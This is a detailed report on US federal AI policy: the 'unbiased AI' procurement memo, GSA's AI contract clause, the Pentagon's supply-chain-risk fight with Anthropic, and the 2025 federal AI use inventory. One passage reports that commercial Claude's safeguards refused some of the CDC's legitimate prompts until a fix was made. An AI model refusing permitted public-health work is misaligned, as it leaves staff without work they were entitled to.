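On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which concerns large language models (LLMs), the generative models that answer prompts in ordinary language. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued on 11 December as memorandum M-26-04, turned the order into purchasing rules. The memorandum covers every LLM that an agency buys, for any purpose, except in national security systems. Agencies don't have to apply it to models they get under a free open-source licence, but they should check those models before use.

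The order sets two principles for LLMs. The first, "truth-seeking", requires an LLM to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

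Agencies must request at least four things from every vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can request the results of the vendor's bias tests, the standing instructions that steer the model's answers, and details of content filters and of any training outside the United States. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with rules from any government other than the US federal one, which, as worded, includes American states as well as foreign countries. OMB tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or similarly sensitive data.

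Every new LLM contract must include terms on the principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Contracts should make the requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that the agency can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

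The administration says it wants AI output to be reliable and free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The underlying concern is reasonable, because if thousands of officials use one model to draft letters and summarise evidence, a slant in that model affects all their work in the same direction, and few of them would notice.

Measuring such a slant is much harder than prohibiting it. OMB's example of a test is to send the model pairs of prompts on political topics. Suppose an agency writes 200 pairs, each asking for the best argument for one party's policy and then for the other's, and the model refuses 3% of the first set and 7% of the second. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 4.3 percentage points, so the 4-point gap could be chance. A larger test would shrink the margin of error, but someone would still have to decide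 which two prompts are a fair match, and people of different politics will disagree about that. The two principles can also conflict, because where the evidence strongly favours one side, a truthful answer will not look neutral to the other.

M-26-04 sets no pass mark for any of this. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the requirement technically and contractually "unworkable".

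The critics are right about measurement, but vendors can meet the minimum requirements largely with documents that developers tend to write anyway. The greater danger is that an official who dislikes a model's answers could threaten to end a contract over a standard that nobody can define.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, tried to put OMB's rules into one standard clause. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) dates the first draft to 6 March 2026. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, but delayed doing so and gave vendors until 3 April to comment.

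GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not have refused a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, though the vendor would not have had to retrain the model. Vendors would also have had to disclose, within 30 days of the award, every AI system they used in the work.

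GSA published a much narrower draft in June. The licence now covered only the purposes in the contract, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell. GSA received more than 75 comments on this draft, then issued a final text, described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
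|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for incidental use and common products | AI that the government buys, including AI-enabled document tools; not contractors' internal AI |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of American LLMs | Contractors need not pass foreign-control rules down to fully open models |
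| Neutrality | Both principles, with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma | Both principles, without that example | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Vendor liable, no cap | Vendor liable up to a cap, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Vendor liable for up to 25% of the affected order |

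Much of the vendors' opposition to the June draft was about who should be responsible for a model. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, whose platform can run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected on behalf of developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with the government and never see its data. It argued that these developers could not accept the clause's duties, so agencies would lose access to their models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a vendors' association, argued that contractors generally can't guarantee a model's neutrality.

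PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted a phased timetable and lighter burdens.

GSA accepted part of this. Duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is roughly what Nvidia wanted. The exemption from foreign-control rules covers models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data, but not if they publish only the weights. Vendors must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes the model significantly more biased, less safe or less accurate. This requirement partly fills the gap M-25-22 left on updates.

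GSA removed most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording but can still request documents about those principles. It also reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the final version left less room for political misuse than the drafts, but that an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor".

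The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that the agency can apply without first completing a formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. A formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come.

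### The order to stop using Anthropic's products

The "any lawful Government purpose" wording in GSA's first draft closely resembled a demand that the Defense Department had already made of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The dispute over that demand led to an attempt to remove Anthropic as a supplier to the whole government.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background to a disagreement between the Defense Department and Anthropic over restrictions on Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August GSA announced a deal to supply a government version, Claude Gov, to all three branches of government. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to accept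 "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. It still restricted use for lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough, and for mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. In a social media post on 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, accusing it of endangering troops and trying to "strong-arm" the military. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The Department's chief information officer then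 ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The effects reached well beyond the $200 million agreement. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* found 25 mentions of Claude in agencies' latest inventories, mostly at the State Department and the health department. Defence contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

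Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had used two statutes to designate the company, so it had to sue in two courts. The courts reached different results.

In California, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and misused the first statute. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once it was deployed in a national security system. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin thought this hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic's services, or with continuing talks about using its newer model, Mythos. *The Pentagon can stop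 buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order permanently blocks the challenged measures but lets the Department choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the Department. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that the harm to Anthropic was financial and fairly contained, whereas a suspension would have had judges managing how the military gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". On 25 September a panel ruled 2–1 for the Department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

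The two rulings apply different laws and reflect different views of what a buyer may reasonably fear. A vendor that can't alter an installed model still trains the next version, and the customer can't fully inspect the effects of that training. This is true of every AI supplier, so the case against Anthropic depends on how well its refusal predicts its future conduct. Lin could point to Anthropic's open negotiation and repeated offers to help the Department move to another supplier. The Department could answer that a military buyer shouldn't have to wait for a failure to learn how a vendor will behave, and courts usually give the executive considerable latitude on such judgements.

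For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide order and the ban on unrelated business. Further court action could change both. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

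### Depending on one supplier

The Department worried that a supplier could veto military operations. Anthropic had little practical ability to do so, because its restrictions on Claude Gov existed only in the contract. The company couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used the model.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the court record contains no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Still, public health staff depended on a vendor and had to wait for it to change what its product would answer. GSA's first draft would have prohibited refusals that came from a vendor's discretionary policy, but a contract term alone doesn't change how a model responds.

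Leaving a supplier is slow even when the customer is determined to do it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, yet his department allowed up to 180 days for removal. The portability terms in M-25-22 would help an agency move its data, but they don't make a new model behave like the old one. If the housing tool ran on Claude and the vendor had to switch models, the agency would need to repeat its tests and retrain its caseworkers.

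An agency may not know that it uses Claude, because Claude can be built into another company's product and the agency's inventory might list only that product. Agencies listed versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for 102 uses, about four times as many as mentioned Claude. A similar order against Microsoft would be far more disruptive, and M-25-22 doesn't require agencies to have a second supplier ready.

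## The 2025 inventory: counting the government's uses of AI

The government's inventory of AI uses is the best public place to look up which agencies use Claude or Copilot, and for what. OMB published the combined 2025 edition on 14 April 2026, with 3,611 uses. Reports on the same data put the one-year increase at either 105% or 69%, and the number of agencies included at either 56 or 41. The figures differ because of what counts as an entry and the day OMB took its count.

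### How a use becomes an entry

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Agencies count scenarios rather than software, so one program with three purposes can make three entries. They list uses that are in development or on order, pilots, uses in full operation, and retired uses, which stay on the list for one more year. AI built by contractors and AI inside larger applications also count. Staff who aren't sure whether a use counts should include it.

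OMB sorts these uses into two lists. The first covers 20 kinds of everyday office AI, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents, writing code, planning travel and unlocking phones by face recognition. An agency only has to certify once that it uses AI for these things, no matter how many of its offices do. Every other use gets its own entry on the second list, and so does any high-impact use, even if it would otherwise belong on the first. The total of 3,611 counts only entries on the second list.

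The inventory leaves out defence, intelligence and national security systems. It also leaves out basic and applied research, with three exceptions. An agency must list a research use if the aim is an application for the agency itself, if an approved agreement exists to move it into operations, or if it already helps to "control or significantly influence" outcomes for individuals, a phrase kept from M-24-10.

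An entry can have up to 32 fields. For the housing agency's income-checking tool, the agency would name the vendor, describe the problem and the tool's output, give the start date, and answer questions about training data, personal information and any demographic variables in the model. Because the tool is high-impact and in full operation, nine more fields would cover the minimum practices. Most of these are multiple choice, so the agency would report whether it had tested the tool, but not that the tool wrongly flagged 3% of eligible households. There is also no field for how many households the tool checks (200,000), how many staff use it, or what it costs.

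Agencies may keep a use off the public list if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy, such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. OMB forbids agencies from withholding a use because the public never interacts with it, or to hide inefficiency, law-breaking or embarrassment. The Justice Department acknowledged that its 2025 list was incomplete for legal reasons. MeriTalk's Hansen reported that the department chose to publish parts of the affected entries instead of dropping them.

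The timetable slipped in 2025. Internal guidance obtained by FedScoop gave agencies until 4 November to send their lists to OMB and until 2 December to publish them, but the first date fell within a 43-day government shutdown. OMB moved the deadlines to 22 December and 28 January 2026, and some agencies missed those too. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first posted its list on 10 February. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) has files dated 7 April and 4 May, the latter after OMB had published the combined list.

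OMB compiled the 3,611 uses in its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* from what agencies had posted publicly, according to the inventory's notice. OMB didn't use the fuller submissions it also holds. The count therefore leaves out any use that an agency withheld entirely.

### Who reported what

Five agencies account for just over half of the entries:

| Agency | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
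| Health and Human Services | 271 | 447 | +65% |
| NASA | 18 | 425 | +2,261% |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 | +60% |
| Energy | 79 | 340 | +330% |
| Justice | 240 | 314 | +31% |
| All others | 1,296 | 1,718 | +33% |
| Total | 2,133 | 3,611 | +69% |

Many of these uses were not yet in operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 deployed and piloted uses, about half the total. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of entries with deployment information were in a pilot or an earlier stage. Agencies had already retired about 9% of the uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. These three figures are consistent if between 1,100 and 1,400 uses were in full operation, or roughly a third of the total. Justice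 was further along than most agencies, with 188 active uses out of the 315 on its own list, which has one more use than OMB's version.

In Brookings's breakdown by agency size, the 13 agencies with more than 15,000 employees supplied 76% of the 2025 entries, up from 69% the year before. They averaged 211 uses each, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at the 11 agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Brookings concludes that large agencies are expanding their use of AI faster, partly because their missions differ and perhaps because they have more staff and money for experiments.

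That is probably right, but including NASA exaggerates the trend. With NASA excluded from both years, the large agencies' share rises from about 69% to 73%. A small agency may also have little reason to list more than a handful of uses. The Presidio Trust, which runs a park in San Francisco, reported five uses in 2024 and would not be expected to keep pace with a hospital system.

Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact, 12% of the total. Veterans Affairs alone had 215 of them, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres. It labelled 59% of its uses high-impact, compared with 7% across all other agencies. Health and Human Services, which had the longest list of uses, reported very few as high-impact, and NASA reported one. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight. Veterans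 Affairs runs hospitals, so it has more AI near patients than NASA does, but the health department's low number is harder to explain by the kind of work it does. Some of the variation must come from how agencies read the definition, since they also placed 110 uses in a new category for AI that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that they decided is not.

The inventory is less reliable on what the AI is for. Science was the most common subject in 2025, mainly because of NASA, followed by administration, IT, law enforcement and health. But agencies left the subject blank for a large portion of entries, and OMB had changed the categories since 2024. Figures for single agencies are easier to interpret. Law enforcement accounts for 54% of Justice's uses and 36% of Homeland Security's, while health and medical services make up 45% at Veterans Affairs but only 20% at the health department. The health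 department's other uses include two tools its Administration for Children and Families uses to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

### Where 105% and 69% come from

Both growth rates use the same 2025 total. They differ because OMB published two totals for 2024.

Agencies had to submit their 2024 lists by 16 December of that year. At OMB's first count the next day, its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. Several agencies were late, and OMB added their lists as they came in. By 23 January, the 2025 version listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies.

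The four late additions were the departments of Justice (240 uses), Transportation (66) and Education (54), and the National Credit Union Administration (16). Their combined 376 uses equal the difference between the two totals.

Government Executive and Global Government Forum compared 3,611 with the original 2024 total and reported a rise of 105%. Brookings and FedScoop used the revised total and reported 69%, or "nearly 70%". The second comparison is right, because the first treats every AI use at the Justice Department as new in 2025, including the 240 the department had listed a year earlier. The mistake is easy to make because *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), the official summary of the 2024 results, came out eight days before the revised count and used the lower figures.

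Riskier uses fell from 16.5% of the inventory in 2024 to 12% in 2025, although their number rose by 27%, from 351 to 445. The 2024 figures include 124 uses at Justice that the first 2024 count left out. That count had 227 riskier uses, or 13%, which would make the share look almost unchanged. In 2024 these uses were labelled "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", the categories that preceded "high-impact". OMB changed the definition between the two inventories, and agencies relabelled some uses as a result.

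Even 69% overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA told FedScoop that its jump from 18 uses to 425 did not reflect any major change in its strategy or actual use. It had started to report research projects that it previously left out. A change in OMB's rules is the likely reason. The summary of the 2024 rules on OMB's page lists only two exceptions to the research exemption, for AI that influences decisions about individuals and AI with an agreement to go into operation. The 2025 instructions list a third, for research meant to produce an application for the agency, which could cover much of NASA's work with AI.

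The Department of Energy's inventory grew in 2023, which the department attributed to a clearer definition of research, then shrank in 2024. Energy and NASA officials told GAO that another clarification of the same definition caused their 2024 declines.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Completed 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
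| Completed count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Completed count, without NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

The last row may be too strict, since some of Energy's 261 additional uses are presumably real. A reasonable guess is that the uses agencies would have reported under both years' rules grew by about 50%. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that better reporting, new uses and NASA probably all contributed to the increase.

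Nobody can tell entry by entry which uses are new. OMB wants each use to have a permanent identifier, but not every agency keeps one, and OMB left the identifiers out of the combined lists for 2023 and 2024. Brookings had to match uses by agency and name, and found matches for just over 1,000. The remaining 2,600 or so in the 2025 list could be new or old uses under new names.

### Fifty-six agencies or 41

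Government Executive counted 56 submitting agencies, while Brookings counted 41 that documented individual uses. The other 15 or so probably submitted something but documented no individual uses. The US International Trade Commission (USITC), which investigates trade disputes, fits this description. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reports only commercial office products, chiefly Microsoft's Copilot for tasks like sorting email and writing first drafts. The commission complied with the reporting rules, but none of its AI uses are included in the 3,611.

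The completed 2024 list also had 41 agencies, but not the same 41. Nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, so at least nine from the previous year must have dropped out, assuming that Brookings and OMB count agencies the same way. Some of them may have had nothing left to report once office software had its own list.

### GAO's count of generative AI

The headline total doesn't separate generative AI from older kinds, such as software that predicts equipment failures. GAO separated them for 2023 and 2024 by asking the 11 agencies in its 2025 study to confirm which of their entries used generative AI.

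Generative AI grew from 6% of these agencies' AI uses in 2023 (32 of 571) to 25% in 2024 (282 of 1,110), accounting for almost half of the growth in total uses. Other uses grew by 54%, from 539 to 828. Seven of the 11 agencies reported generative AI in 2023, and ten did in 2024. NASA, which had reported some in 2023, was the only one to report none in 2024.

Generative AI uses rose ninefold in one year, but more than half of the 282 uses were not ready to run. In 84 cases the agency had only written down a need and the main requirements, and in another 75 it was still buying or building the system. GAO also chose only agencies that had publicly reported generative AI in at least one of the two years, which left out agencies that had never used it and tilted the sample towards growth. GAO considered the data reliable enough for "a general overview" of the number and type of uses, and the ninefold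 figure is best treated that way.

GAO's series would be hard to extend to 2025. Most of the generative AI uses GAO found were for internal support, compared with 15% for government services and 9% for health. Much of that support work now fits OMB's list of everyday office AI uses, which agencies certify with a single line. An agency that gave every employee a chatbot in 2025 could therefore have reported fewer generative uses than in 2024.

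### What the entries leave out

Two agencies with the same number of entries can use AI to very different degrees, and one agency's count can fall while its use grows. Suppose a department's ten entries are small scripts that each help one analyst sort documents. The next year it retires them all and gives 60,000 employees a general assistant that does the same job and many others. Once the retired scripts drop off the list, the department may have no individual entries, although it uses far more AI than before.

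The inventory also omits some uses it should include. Brookings notes that it doesn't account for AI work by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that Trump launched in early 2025 to find waste and fraud with "modern technology". The omission is serious because DOGE worked across many agencies and explicitly linked AI to job cuts, which made its tools some of the most controversial in government. An outsider can't tell from the inventory what those tools were or whether any would have counted as high-impact.

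Ordinary disorganisation probably explains more of the gaps. The Small Business Administration posted its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found in September that the list was missing a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for what contracting documents called a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". OMB had clearly told agencies to include pilots and to err on the side of inclusion, but the SBA had no working system for finding out what its own staff were doing. The inspector general recommended that it set up a process for collecting AI uses from all its offices, and the agency agreed.

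Other agencies have had similar trouble. In an earlier audit of 23 civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 of them correct their inventories by adding required information and aligning the data with the guidance. Brookings found that some offices still don't know what to report or in how much detail.

A use can also disappear from the inventory without explanation. The FBI listed Amazon's image-recognition service Rekognition in 2023, but FedScoop could not find it in the Justice Department's list for 2024. The FBI might have stopped using it, withheld it or described it differently. Agencies are supposed to mark discontinued uses as retired for a year, which would rule out the first explanation if they followed the rule.

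The inventory is still good evidence that a particular agency has a particular tool, and journalists and auditors have found things in it that agencies would not have announced. A tool's absence from the inventory is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, and the total is a very poor measure of how many people use AI or how many decisions it affects.

### Counting people and money instead

One alternative is to count the staff who have access to a chatbot. In April 2026 Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the 24 CFO Act agencies had reported deploying at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more in 2025. This indicates scale much better than the number of entries does. The share is surprisingly high, because several of the 24, such as the National Science Foundation and the Education Department, have far fewer than 10,000 employees.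 Ueland may have been counting licences or contractors as well.

OMB collects some of the underlying numbers in the list of everyday office AI. The trade commission gave a range of 1 to 100 licences or users for each kind of task. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with a separate spreadsheet of estimated licence counts across the department. Licence counts can overstate use, because plenty of people have Copilot on their computer and never open it.

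Surveys measure actual use more directly. Gallup found that 43% of public-sector employees used AI at work in the last quarter of 2025, up from 28% in spring 2024 and 17% in spring 2023. The figure for the private sector was 41%. But Gallup counts anyone who uses AI "at least a few times a year", according to Smart Cities Dive. Only 21% of public-sector employees used it daily or several times a week, compared with 25% in the private sector, though the public-sector share had doubled since 2023. Most public-sector employees work for states, cities and school districts, so the survey is only a rough guide to AI use in federal agencies.

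Gallup's more recent *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 32% of all US employees used AI frequently in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it every day. If the gap between government workers and all employees has stayed about the same, the 21% figure for government workers is already out of date.

The share can be much higher within a single agency. More than 80% of OPM's employees use AI in some capacity for their work, according to a staff survey in OPM's *Time for a check up*. OPM has invested heavily in AI training and has reason to want a good result, and "in some capacity" could mean one query a month. Even so, the gap between 43% and 80% is large enough to suggest that management affects how many employees use AI. This fits Gallup's finding that employees whose managers actively support AI are nearly twice as likely to use it often.

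The inventory has no field for spending, so a reader can't distinguish a $50,000 experiment from a $50 million system. Contract records help only in individual cases, and they don't match the inventory. The $300,000 fraud pilot should have been on the Small Business Administration's list but wasn't. The Defense Department's agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, didn't have to be on any public list. When AI comes bundled with ordinary office software, the agency may not be able to work out what it paid for the AI.

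The simplest improvement would be to ask agencies about the scale of the uses that matter most. An agency estimates how many people use Copilot to sort their email, but not how many households a benefits tool assesses in a year. Adding fields for the number of users and the number of people affected would fix that. As far as public records show, OMB had not issued instructions or results for the 2026 inventory by early December. That isn't unusual, since the combined 2025 list took until the following April, and it leaves time to add the two fields.

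## The April 2026 deadline for high-impact uses

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document the seven minimum practices for every high-impact use or stop using the AI. An earlier deadline under the Biden administration's memorandum had little effect at first. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that 206 of the 227 risky uses in OMB's first 2024 count received extensions of up to a year. Agencies mostly wanted more time for independent evaluations, impact assessments and work on emerging risks.

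M-25-21 allows no extensions. An agency that wasn't ready by the April 2026 deadline could stop using the AI, waive a required practice, run the use as a pilot, or reclassify the use as not high-impact.

### What agencies reported in April

FedScoop reporters made the broadest public check of compliance. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, they asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the inventories.

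| Agency | Position in April 2026 | Gap or change |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place; non-compliant uses paused or discontinued | Lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Complied; safeguard fields complete for 90 deployed uses | Moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | Inventory shows monitoring unfinished and no independent review |
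| State | Decommissioned nothing | Retired one high-impact pilot; lists no appeal process for the other two uses |
| General Services Administration | Terminated nothing | Inventory doesn't sort uses by risk |
| EPA | Still checking | One deployed use not fully compliant; a records system relabelled |
| Energy | No reply | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply | No updated inventory |

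NASA's answer contradicts its inventory, because independent review is part of the required impact assessment. The reply from Veterans Affairs matters most because the department has almost half of the government's high-impact uses. The 90 it has deployed include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams.

The late agencies included Justice, with 114 high-impact uses, and Homeland Security, with 55. Together they account for 38% of all high-impact uses in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's combined file. Before the deadline, several parts of the Justice Department had said their required assessments were still in progress, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

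Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse, because everyone knew the deadline was coming. A shutdown can delay a web page, but it is a much weaker excuse for any safeguards missing from tools that stayed in use, such as Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and match them against a database.

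### Homeland Security's July update

Homeland Security posted its new inventory in July. The department had filled in most of the safeguard fields, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found several uses that it had moved outside the rules' scope.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) returned its licence-plate reader to pilot status ten months after the tool became operational, and deleted its answers about safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices only if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. ICE may have cut the programme back to meet those conditions, but it gave no explanation.

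Customs and Border Protection also downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased answers it had already given. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the agency had "done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." M-25-21 normally requires agencies to publish their reasons for such a decision.

Homeland Security did give a reason for downgrading a database that immigration officers search with face recognition to detect fraud when they screen visa applicants. The department considers it an advanced search function whose results aren't a principal basis for any decision. FedScoop reported that in January the department had used similar reasoning for ELITE, a lead-finding tool from Palantir, arguing that its output was only address data. Because the department stated its reasons, outsiders can dispute them, for example by pointing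 out that an address could still determine which homes officers visit.

The July update corrected some entries in the other direction. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory listed it as pre-deployment. Agencies must complete the safeguard fields only for fully deployed uses, so this error effectively exempted the tool from them.

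### The two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge

In its April inventory, the Energy Department changed two AI uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the minimum practices. One was Copilot for Microsoft 365, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and the other was Copilot Studio, a product for building custom assistants. The timing looks suspicious, but one of the two changes is easy to defend.

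The output of an assistant that drafts emails and summarises reports isn't normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety. OMB's reporting instructions normally treat first drafts and summaries as everyday office uses. Somebody at Oak Ridge may have been thinking of the last interest listed in OMB's definition, which covers sensitive and classified information. But the definition applies to decisions that rest on the AI's output, and the concern with an office assistant is usually what it can read, which other security rules address.

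Copilot Studio is harder to classify because staff can build different kinds of assistants with it. An assistant that answers questions about travel expenses is harmless, but one that engineers rely on to check a procedure for hazardous chemicals could well be on OMB's list. The label applies to a use rather than to software, so Energy would have to classify each assistant separately.

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes a checklist for identifying high-impact uses, and says the chief AI officer will decide on a waiver or termination if a use's owner can't apply the required practices. Outside the yearly inventory and purchasing reviews, though, the process relies largely on owners to report their own uses. The department didn't say whether anyone had applied the checklist to the two Copilots.

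It is also unclear whether M-25-21 applies to Oak Ridge. A contractor runs the laboratory, and OMB's definition of "agency" excludes such facilities. But the memorandum covers AI used "on behalf of" agencies, and the Energy Department included the two tools in its inventory.

Another Energy entry covers AI from the company Dataminr, which the department has used since January 2025 to report incidents near nuclear security sites and its other locations, "in place of a large team" that would otherwise have had to build such a system. Energy listed no risk-mitigation measures for it, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026). The department presumably didn't label it high-impact, since the two Copilots appear to have been the only deployed uses given that label. Yet OMB's list includes safety-critical functions of emergency services. If staff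 rely mainly on these alerts to decide whether to respond, the tool is a far better candidate for the label than Copilot.

### Why waivers are so rare

The one waiver that FedScoop described was also at an Energy laboratory, Los Alamos. The chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. But Energy had labelled the tool not high-impact, which would make the waiver unnecessary.

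As of autumn 2025, agencies had described their waiver procedures but had not reported any waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found 20 compliance plans, 17 of which covered waivers. Labor, Veterans Affairs, the Export-Import Bank and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency confirmed that they had found no AI uses that needed a waiver.

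By 3 April 2026, agencies had to publish a summary of every active waiver. For uses they kept off the public inventory, OMB still required them to disclose at least the number of waivers. Agencies with no waivers or determinations were supposed to say so publicly. Most inventories don't mention waivers, so an outsider can't tell whether an agency had none or didn't report them.

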